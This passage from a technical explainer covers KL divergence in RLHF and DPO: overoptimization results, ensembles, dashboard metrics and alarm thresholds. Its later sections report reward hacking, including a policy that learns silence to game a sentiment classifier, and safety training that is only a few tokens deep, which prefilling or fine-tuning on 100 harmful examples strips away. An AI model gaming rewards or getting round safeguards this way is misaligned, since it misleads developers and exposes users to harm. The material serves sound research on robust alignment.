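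The penalty, then, limits how far the model moves without changing its direction. It helps if the run would otherwise go past the peak, and it does harm if it stops the run too soon. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give an example of a penalty that was too strong. They trained models to write stories with online DPO, in which the policy keeps producing new pairs of responses and a judge model picks the better one. With the KL coefficient at 0.1, the best gold rating was 357 points on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings. At 0.002, the weakest setting they tried, it was 1,122. The corresponding KLs, after smoothing, were only 0.06 and 0.89 nats. Weaker penalties generally gave higher gold ratings, and the experiment did not identify a safe limit.

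### DPO and its relatives

DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven KL coefficients and trained for one pass over 92,000 preference pairs. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, on 256 held-out posts.

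The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak penalties, most models performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from the reference policy and overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

With win rate in place of the gold score, the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as the formula. The evidence therefore supports √KL as the scale and a curve that rises and then falls, but it doesn't show that the formula's logarithm is right.

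Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the DPO loss, which many different policies can minimize. The loss depends only on responses in the dataset, which are a tiny part of what the model could write. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. In the dataset's two comparisons, one labeler preferred A to B and another preferred B to A. The loss is lowest when the policy makes A and B equally likely. A policy that gives each 50% does this, and so does one that gives each 1% and gives the other 98% to C, which no labeler saw. In a small artificial environment, all three methods moved probability onto sequences absent from the data.

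### Reward-model ensembles

A policy can exploit a reward model's error more easily when no other reward model is scoring it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models, using five proxy reward models at once. The five were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers also flipped 25% of the labels in some experiments to imitate disagreement among people.

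They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five proxies score one response at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all of them score another at 1.5. The mean is higher for the first response, 2 to 1.5, because of a single outlier. The lowest score and the mean minus half the variance are both higher for the second, by 1.5 to 1 and 1.5 to 0 respectively.

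With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization up to n = 12,500, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it without lowering quality. With a single reward model, removing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

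An ensemble can't catch an error that all its members make. If all five proxies had scored the first response at 6, every rule would have chosen it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that several kinds of reward hacking survived ensembling because the members had similar error patterns. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they require much more compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that need less compute, including ensembles that share most of their parameters and methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one. Models that share so much may well share more mistakes.

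### Matching the KL budget to the preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but did not find a clean formula for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a formula from a simplified model.

The model has a large pool of possible responses. Each has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool suitable as answers. The developer has M comparisons between responses in the pool and can choose any policy whose KL from the starting policy is at most K. The gain Δ is the average true reward of the responses that this policy gives, minus the starting policy's average. Up to small constants inside the logarithm, the gain can't exceed

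Δ ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(pM)))

The bound combines a limit from KL with a limit from the data. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by δ requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/(2σ²) nats, so a divergence of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Even with perfect knowledge of those 2pM responses, the developer could only pick the best one, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

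With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, pM is 1,000 and its logarithm is 6.9. A budget of 3 nats allows a maximum gain of 2.4σ, and a budget of 6.9 nats allows 3.7σ. Raising the budget further does not raise the maximum gain. Ten times as much data would raise the useful budget by only 2.3 nats, to 9.2, and the maximum gain to 4.3σ.

Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the budget K grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks letting the policy exploit the proxy. They also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of the bound, which shows that the bound can't be tightened by more than that factor.

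The advice is easier to use for scaling an existing KL budget than for setting one, because p is hard to measure for a real model and the theory assumes a policy that uses its KL as efficiently as possible, which PPO does not do. The bound also levels off instead of turning down, so it explains why gains stop but not why quality falls.

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They measured the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M) for this proxy. With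 clean labels and the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than the alternatives.

The experiment is strong evidence that returns to preference data grow slowly, on a logarithmic curve. It is weaker evidence for the advice about K, because the fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. The team also tested an idealized form of KL-regularized training by reweighting sampled responses and got similar results, but they did not train a policy or use human preferences.

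### Finding the turning point without a gold model

A team working with human preferences has no gold model, but it can build a rough substitute from its own data. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They tuned policies against one, the train model, and used the other, the test model, only for evaluation. In every run the two scores agreed at first, but the test score later fell below the train score. In the run that Lambert reproduces, further gains in the train score stopped raising the test score after about 150,000 training samples. The scores agreed for longer when the reward models were larger.

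At each checkpoint, a team samples responses to a fixed set of prompts, scores them with the train and test reward models, estimates the KL and plots both scores against √KL. The scores need a common zero, such as the starting policy's average. When the curves separate, the policy is gaining reward that the other half of the data does not support. A gap is a warning but not yet a reason to stop, because ordinary noise in the train model also produces one. The turning point is where the test model's score stops rising. A DPO run can use the same plot if the team trains the policy on one half of the comparisons and a reward model on the other.

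Splitting the data means each reward model is trained on half as many comparisons, which makes it easier to exploit. The turning point may therefore come earlier than it would with a reward model trained on all the data. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule the difference is small, since halving M lowers log(pM) by only 0.7.

The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor substitute for the plot, because accuracy on fixed responses predicts the outcome of training poorly. Raychev and colleagues tuned policies against successive checkpoints of the same reward model. A checkpoint that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than a later one that agreed 82.3% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found little relation between how well a DPO-trained model ranked preference pairs and how good its summaries were.

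The two halves usually come from the same labelers and the same kinds of prompts, so both reward models can make the same mistake. If labelers tended to prefer confident answers, both scores will keep rising as the policy becomes overconfident. Bai and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers to compare responses from snapshots of the policy taken during training. The policies improved a great deal, but less than the reward model predicted. If a later checkpoint scores one point higher than an earlier one on typical prompts, but people prefer it only 55% of the time instead of the 73% that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, most of the apparent gain is not real. To limit the cost, a team can collect human comparisons only for a few checkpoints on either side of the suspected peak.

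People reading the responses can also notice problems that don't show up in average scores. In one of Raychev and colleagues' story-writing runs, 94% of the responses at the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began with the same line.

Quality can start to fall at different distances from the starting point for different kinds of prompts. In an early project, Bai and colleagues found that their policy had gone too far on harmlessness but could still improve on helpfulness. It answered any slightly sensitive question with exaggerated caution, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Refusing is easier to learn than helping, so the harmlessness score reached its limit first. A single curve for all prompts would have averaged the two scores. The team partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and a lower KL limit would not have had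 the same effect.

### When a small KL allows a large false gain

Experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that a policy is fairly safe while it stays close to the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that staying close may not be enough if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy without any real improvement.

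The proof constructs such a policy by making a few extremely overrated responses slightly more common. Suppose the chance that the reference policy's response scores above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. If the new policy produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Scores above a million occur once in 10^18 responses, and producing them once in 100,000 times also raises the average reward by about 10 or more, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Real quality would hardly change, because users would get an ordinary response nearly every time.

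This trick does not work with light-tailed errors. If the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), each of the two policies has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the starting model, and going further into the tail does not reduce it. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty is weakened.

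The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. So did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens, but the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the reward model's errors are light-tailed too.

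This evidence makes the extreme case unlikely for these two models, but it doesn't explain ordinary overoptimization, which light-tailed, independent errors should not cause. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also tend to make responses worse. That would fit the tornado answer and the overlong responses better than a few extreme scores would.

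Heavy tails are still worth guarding against, because the run would look excellent to a developer who watched only the average reward and the KL. Checking the highest individual scores would expose the problem, and capping the reward would prevent it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses that have become vastly more probable. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses. For the two policies in the example, it is 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so it rises as the trick becomes more extreme, while KL falls towards zero. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate attacks on the reward model, they found that Rényi penalties kept the proxy and gold scores closer together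 than a KL penalty did.

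## How is a KL dashboard read during a run?

Training libraries record averages at every update, and teams plot them on a dashboard. A rise of 10 nats in KL can accompany real progress, reward hacking or a software fault, so teams read the KL curve together with the others.

### The curves and their names

Open-source libraries log most of the useful curves automatically. For the TRL library, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* lists the metric names for GRPO runs, and *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) lists those for the PPO and DPO trainers. For verl, *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) documents the metrics that compare the sampling software with the training software. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* includes KL, entropy, reward statistics, response length and gradient norm among its metrics.

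| Curve | What it adds | Example of a log name |
|---|---|---|
| KL to the reference | Distance from the starting model | `kl` (TRL, GRPO), `objective/kl` (TRL, PPO) |
| Update KL | Size of the latest change to the policy | `policy/approxkl_avg` (TRL, PPO) |
| Sampler–trainer KL | Disagreement between two programs about the same tokens | `rollout_corr/kl` (verl) |
| Reward | The score that training maximizes | `reward` (TRL, GRPO), `objective/scores` (TRL, PPO) |
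| Held-out reward | Whether a second reward model confirms the gain | Usually a custom metric |
| Entropy | Variety in the choice of next token | `entropy` (TRL, GRPO) |
| Response length | Growth, shrinkage and truncation | `completions/mean_length` (TRL, GRPO) |
| Clip fraction | Share of tokens at the limit on a single update | `clip_ratio/region_mean` (TRL, GRPO) |

In TRL, a team can track the held-out reward by adding the second reward model as a reward function with a weight of zero. The library then logs that model's average score without using it in training.

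The names of the KL curves are easy to confuse. TRL's `kl` compares the policy with the reference policy, while `approx_kl` in RLinf's *Training Metrics* compares the policy before and after an update. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.10 under the reference policy. The sampler generates it with a probability of 0.20, the trainer gives it 0.21 using the same parameters, and an update raises that to 0.25. The log-ratio is then 0.92 for the total drift from the reference policy, 0.17 for the update, and 0.05 for the mismatch between the trainer and the sampler.

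Small updates can add up to a large drift or almost none, and the update KL looks the same in both cases. If 100 updates of 0.0001 nats all push the policy in the same direction, the total is about 1 nat, because KL grows with the square of the distance. If they push in unrelated directions, the total is about 0.01 nats.

The clip fraction is the share of tokens that hit a safety limit in PPO and GRPO. Both algorithms compare each token's new probability with its old one and remove the incentive to push the ratio outside a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. A persistently high clip fraction suggests that the learning rate is too high or the batches are too noisy, according to walkinglabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary*. Von Csefalvay's sample code also warns when the fraction is below 1%, but that warning is misleading under TRL's default GRPO settings. TRL makes one update per batch, so the old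 and new policies are identical when it computes the ratio, and no token reaches the limit. TRL's `completions/clipped_ratio` is a separate metric that measures the share of responses that hit the maximum length.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Large runs generate responses with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same parameters but do the arithmetic in a different order, so rounding errors make their probabilities differ slightly. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny difference can change which subnetworks a token goes through.

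Rounding differences between the sampler and the trainer can alone ruin a run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares vLLM with a sampler built to match the trainer's probabilities exactly. With vLLM, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With the exact sampler, it reached 0.753.

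The usual KL curves may not show a gap between the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities. In one of the project's GRPO runs, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the update KL stayed nearly flat. The update KL excluded the gap because both the old and the new probabilities came from the trainer. When the researchers took the old probabilities from the sampler instead, the KL estimates rose noticeably.

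The average disagreement between the sampler and the trainer can also hide a few extreme tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traced collapses to a few tokens in a response, sometimes only one. The sampler gave such a token a probability above 0.4, while the trainer gave it one as low as 0.01. A log-ratio of 3.7, the gap between 0.4 and 0.01, adds less than 0.004 nats per token to the average for a 1,000-token response. A dashboard therefore needs to show the largest disagreement in each batch as well as the average.

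A second source of disagreement is the age of the sampler's parameters, which can be several updates old when sampling is asynchronous. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two sources by scoring each token a third time, with the trainer's software and the sampler's old parameters. They found that the part due to rounding stays roughly constant during training, while the part due to age grows with each update. A constant gap therefore points to the software or its numerical precision, while a gap that grows and then drops whenever the sampler receives new parameters points to age.

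Libraries can correct for the disagreement with importance weights, which divide the trainer's probability for each token by the sampler's. The correction becomes unreliable when a few tokens have most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this as a fraction of the batch. It is 1.0 for four equal weights and 0.29 for weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7. When Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an outdated sampler, weighting began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below one half. They also saw collapses that did not show up in KL measured on the sampler's text. To catch these, a team can generate some responses with the current parameters at each checkpoint.

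### Reading the curves together

Reward and KL normally rise together in a successful run, since the policy has to move away from the reference policy to improve. Overoptimization looks the same at first. If the held-out reward has stopped rising, that is a reason to compare responses from the latest checkpoints. In a DPO run, the two curves are not independent evidence, because the logged "reward" is β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy. The margin between preferred and rejected responses can grow while both become less probable, in which case `rewards/chosen` is below zero.

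When KL rises but reward stays flat, the first thing to check is which reward the plot shows. In TRL's PPO trainer, `objective/rlhf_reward` is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. With a β of 0.05, a 10-nat rise in KL cancels a 0.5 rise in the score, so this curve stays flat. If `objective/scores`, which leaves out the penalty, is flat too, the policy is moving away from the reference model without any measured benefit.

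When KL rises but reward stays flat in GRPO, a common reason is that all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, which leaves the algorithm nothing to learn from that prompt (von Csefalvay, 2026, in a later part of *The post-training instrument cluster*). TRL logs the share of such prompts as `frac_reward_zero_std`. Gains on one part of the reward may also cancel losses on another, which would show up in separate plots of each part. If neither explanation fits, the team can repeat a short stretch of the run with a lower learning rate. If the reward is the same and the KL is lower, the extra drift was unnecessary.

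A spike in KL may come from a single response. In a batch of 500, one response with a log-ratio of 500 raises the average by 1 nat. Sorting the batch by log-ratio will find it, and reading it may reveal a malformed prompt or endless repetition. The team should then measure KL on a fixed set of prompts, using checkpoints from before and after the spike. The batch was unusual if that KL has not changed, but if it has jumped too, the policy changed, and the gradient norm and the sampler–trainer curve may show why.

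A KL from the reference near zero can mean that β is too high, the learning rate is too low or the rewards don't vary enough to learn from. In each case the update KL will also be very small. If the update KL is normal but the KL from the reference stays at zero, the reference policy may be changing along with the policy by mistake. A low KL is fine if quality is improving, and some of the story-writing runs of Raychev and colleagues peaked below 1 nat.

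The KL at the first step is a useful test of the setup. The two models are identical at that point, so it should be zero apart from rounding. One cause of a higher value is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so gives different probabilities for the same text. TRL has a setting that disables it.

Entropy can collapse with little effect on KL. If the reference policy uses four ways to open a response equally often and the tuned policy always uses one of them, this change adds only 1.39 nats of KL and cannot add more. Sampling perhaps 20 responses to the same prompt and counting how many differ in substance is a way to check for collapse. Entropy can also rise sharply, which in the LongCat-Next runs tended to coincide with surges in the gradient norm and a growing mismatch between the sampler and the trainer.

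If response length and KL grow together, dividing the total KL by the number of tokens shows how much of the rise comes from length alone. Comparing the reward model's scores for long and short responses of similar quality can then show whether it gives higher scores for length. Longer answers may also be better, especially on reasoning tasks. Truncation complicates the comparison because the reward model may be scoring unfinished answers. von Csefalvay suggests recording the starting model's response lengths before the run and investigating if the mean length changes by more than 30%.

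The following log is invented. KL to the reference is in nats per response, and entropy and sampler–trainer KL are in nats per token.

| Update | Reward | Held-out reward | KL to reference | Entropy | Length (tokens) | Clip fraction | Sampler–trainer KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 200 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| 200 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.1 | 210 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 8 | 1.0 | 230 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
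| 600 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.9 | 340 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 800 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 27 | 0.8 | 520 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 820 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 60 | 1.9 | 510 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

The run looks healthy up to update 400. By update 600 the held-out reward has stalled and responses are 48% longer, so the policy has probably learned to write longer responses because the reward model scores them higher. KL rises by another 11 nats by update 800, but KL per token rises only from 0.047 to 0.052, so most of the increase comes from longer responses.

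The collapse at update 820 has a different cause. The disagreement between the sampler and the trainer is 40 times as large as at update 800, and entropy has more than doubled, which suggests a software or precision fault. Restarting from update 800 after fixing the fault would restore a model that was already overoptimized. The checkpoints from around updates 400 to 600 are better candidates, and human evaluators can choose between them by comparing their outputs.

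### Ways to control the distance

A fixed β is the simplest control, but it doesn't fix the KL. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made the models hard to compare. In some experiments they instead chose a target KL and adjusted β after each batch:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

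new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 8 nats, the measured KL is 12 and β is 0.100. The relative error is 0.5, which is capped at 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If KL stays that high, β takes about 35 updates to double. The cap prevents one noisy batch from changing β much.

Under this controller, the KL curve stays close to the target, so β is a more useful warning. If β keeps climbing while KL stays level, the reward is pulling the policy away from the reference more strongly. The controller also becomes stricter as responses get longer, since a target of 8 nats allows 0.04 nats per token over 200 tokens but only 0.02 over 400.

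verl and OpenRLHF still offer adaptive controllers. Both have a horizon setting, which PyTorch's documentation describes as controlling how aggressively the coefficient changes. Lambert notes that TRL has deleted its version and that most recent recipes use a small fixed β or none.

Early stopping limits drift without changing the objective. A team sets a maximum KL based on earlier experiments, measures KL on fixed prompts at each checkpoint, and ends the run when KL exceeds the maximum. Requiring two checkpoints in a row above the limit avoids stopping because of noise. Some PPO implementations apply a similar rule to the update KL, but that rule only ends training on the current batch. A team can also let the run continue and choose a checkpoint afterwards. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* describes a setting that saves the checkpoint with the best score on a chosen evaluation.

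Developers can also reset the reference policy during the run, which lets the policy keep moving under the same β. Copying the current policy into the reference returns the KL curve to zero. TRL's version is off by default. When turned on, it replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. If this leaves 40% of the distance between the policy and its reference, about 16% (0.4²) of the KL remains, so a reading of 5 nats drops to about 0.8.

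Once a team resets the reference model, the KL curve no longer shows the total drift from the original model. If the team makes three full resets, each when KL reaches 4 nats, and the policy keeps moving in one direction, its KL from the original model is about 36 nats by the third reset. Teams that reset the reference should keep the original model as a second reference. To limit the extra compute, they can use it only at checkpoints, to score a few hundred responses.

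### Training without a KL penalty

TRL's GRPO trainer, like many recipes for reasoning models, sets the KL coefficient β to zero by default. Hugging Face cites several projects, including Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, in which the penalty proved unnecessary. Dropping it also saves memory and time because the trainer doesn't load a reference model. Some recipes keep a very weak penalty. DeepSeek-R1 used a β of 0.001, and OpenRLHF's example recipe for a reasoning model uses 0.00001. A coefficient that small has little effect on training, but it keeps the reference model loaded and the KL curve available.

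These recipes mostly use programs to check answers, so they are weak evidence for dropping the KL penalty in preference tuning, where the policy can exploit a reward model.

Regularization has since returned in another form as models learned to use tools. Lambert explains that drift from the sampler has become the main cause of failure in such training because of long tasks, asynchronous generation and differences between programs. In the TMax project, instability increased when tasks went beyond 10 model turns and was absent below five. Newer methods therefore discard the learning signal from tokens on which the trainer and the sampler differ too much.

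These methods differ in how they measure disagreement. PPO's usual probability ratio is very sensitive to rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. If another token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.59, the ratio is only 1.18, within PPO's usual limit, but the change in probability is 100 times as large. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) and the filter in LongCat-Next use the difference in probability instead. IcePop, which GLM-5 uses, keeps the ratio but discards tokens outside a set range.

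Such a filter can make a run look stable while discarding more and more data. The share of discarded tokens, which verl logs as `rollout_corr/rollout_rs_masked_fraction`, is therefore worth plotting. When β is zero, a team should also track entropy, length, reward spread within groups, effective sample size and the largest sampler–trainer disagreement. TRL doesn't log `kl` in this case, so the team has to do its own measurements of the distance from the starting model at checkpoints.

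### Setting an alarm

No KL threshold works for every run. von Csefalvay's sample code warns at 0.5 by default. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in an experiment with 24-token continuations, so this warning would have gone off in a run that was going as planned. The code also applies the same threshold to the KL from the reference and to the update KL, though the two can differ by orders of magnitude.

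Thresholds for sampler–trainer disagreement aren't universal either. Yingru Li's sample code for verl warns if the KL exceeds 0.1 or the effective sample size falls below 0.3. In the experiment with the outdated sampler, the correction began to fail at an effective sample size of about 0.5, so a warning at 0.3 might have come too late.

A team can set better thresholds from its own successful runs with the same training method, reward model, prompts and length limit. Suppose five such runs had KLs of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 nats at update 400. Their mean is 7.4 and their standard deviation is 1.1, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the mean would trigger at about 10.8 nats. Five runs give only a rough estimate of normal variation, so the team should recalculate the threshold as it completes more. Repeating the calculation at other updates gives a band that rises with the expected curve,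 and an unusually low KL can also trigger an alarm.

Before relying on the band, the team should replay old logs through it to see how early the alarm would have gone off in failed runs and how often it would have gone off for no reason in successful ones. The successful runs should be ones the team left out when calculating the band. False alarms add up quickly when a dashboard has eight curves and checks each one hundreds of times. Requiring several consecutive readings outside the band reduces false alarms but slightly delays real ones.

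An unusual KL is not necessarily harmful, so the team also needs a limit based on quality. If human comparisons in earlier runs showed that responses stopped improving at around 15 nats, the team can schedule a new comparison when KL reaches 12. The team needs to recalculate both thresholds after changing the reward model, the prompts, the maximum length or the KL estimator.

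## Why can a small KL hide a harmful change?

A KL alarm usually tracks an average over many prompts, and a harmful change may affect only a few of them. Kwa and colleagues' result, in which a policy makes a large false gain in reward with a tiny KL, depends on heavy-tailed reward errors. But even without such errors, a policy can start complying with dangerous requests while the average KL barely changes.

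### The least KL a change requires

Take one prompt and sort every possible response into two groups: those that show some behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request, and those that don't. Let p be the total probability of the behaviour under the reference policy and q its probability under the policy. For a response that shows the behaviour, the log-ratio between the two models is log(q/p) plus a log-ratio within the group. For any other response it is log((1−q)/(1−p)) plus a log-ratio within the other group. Averaging over the policy's responses splits the KL exactly, a step that *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses in a proof:

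KL = q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p)) + q·K₁ + (1−q)·K₂

K₁ and K₂ are the KL divergences between the two models within each group. Neither can be negative, so dropping them leaves a lower bound:

KL ≥ q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p))

The KL equals the bound when the policy changes only how often the behaviour occurs and leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged.

Suppose the reference policy complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 responses and the tuned policy complies half the time. The KL on that request is then at least 0.5 × log(500) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.999), or 2.76 nats. If such requests make up 1% of the prompts and nothing else changes, the average KL could rise by as little as 0.028 nats.

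| Compliance rises from 0.1% to | Minimum KL on the affected prompts (nats) | Minimum rise in the average if they are 1% of prompts (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.00014 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| 50% | 2.76 | 0.028 |
| 100% | 6.91 | 0.069 |

A rise of 0.028 nats would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. If the log-ratios of individual responses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over 500 responses has a standard error of 0.13 nats, almost five times the rise.

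The bound also applies to useful behaviour. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses it to show that a policy must move far from the reference policy to reliably solve problems that the reference policy rarely solves.

KL does limit harm when developers measure it on the right prompts. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any behaviour can change by at most √(KL/2), and *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses this to bound the probability of a harmful response. For rare behaviours, the formula above gives a tighter limit. If the KL were 0.028 nats on every prompt, compliance could rise from 0.1% to at most about 1.5% on any of them. But if 0.028 nats is only the average across prompts, compliance could reach 50% on every harmful prompt.

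### Averaging over tokens

Dividing by response length makes the change look even smaller. Over a 300-token response, 2.76 nats is 0.009 nats per token, even though the whole change may be in the first word or two. Once a response begins with "Sure, here is", the reference policy would probably continue it in the same way, so the remaining tokens add little KL.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows a policy using its KL this way. The policy played a teacher talking to a student, with the Mixtral base model as both the reference policy and the student. A sentiment classifier rewarded the policy when the student's replies were positive, and the policy had a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, giving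 the policy half the maximum reward. The policy used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, silence was a likely continuation even under the reference policy, so it added very little KL. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's conversations better in 89% of comparisons.

Cohen and colleagues also tried longer conversations with the same total KL budget, which lowered the KL per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The researchers therefore advise developers to consider total KL instead of KL per token.

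### Safeguards that are a few tokens deep

Refusal training often changes a model mainly at the start of its responses, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions, then fed these answers to Llama-2-7B-Chat and its pretrained base model. At each position, they computed the KL between the two models' next-token distributions, given the harmful text so far, and averaged it over the answers. They did the same for a pair of Gemma models. For both pairs, the KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

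The way refusals begin helps explain why so few tokens are enough. The Llama chat model began 96% of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training could therefore succeed on ordinary tests by teaching the model only how to begin a response. Reinforcement learning does little to correct this. A policy that always opens with a refusal almost never writes the start of a harmful answer, so the reward model rarely penalizes what would come next. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a related explanation for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Later tokens contribute little to the gradient because a pretrained model already tends to continue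 a response consistently with its opening.

Such a safeguard is easy to get around or remove. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model's attack success rate was 42%. They also fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples, which raised the rate on ordinary harmful requests from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The fine-tuned model's KL from the original chat model was again concentrated in the early tokens.

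Harmless training data can do similar damage. Fine-tuning the Llama model to summarize conversations raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a strong penalty on changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens and a weak penalty for later tokens, the rate was 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well. After training on the harmful examples, the rate was 4.6% with the same penalty and 88.9% without it. These results are good evidence that changes to a small part of each response can determine whether a safeguard keeps working.

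The models in these experiments are old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety alignment as shallow. It also shows that the vulnerable part of a response doesn't have to be at the start. Its model assesses the user's intent before deciding whether to answer. The KL between the versions with and without safety training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision. If a model reasons before it answers, a plot of KL over only the first few tokens could miss the change.

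### Refusal training that weakened refusal

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so training can make both less probable and move probability to responses that nobody intended. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred responses' probability "likelihood displacement" and studies where the lost probability goes.

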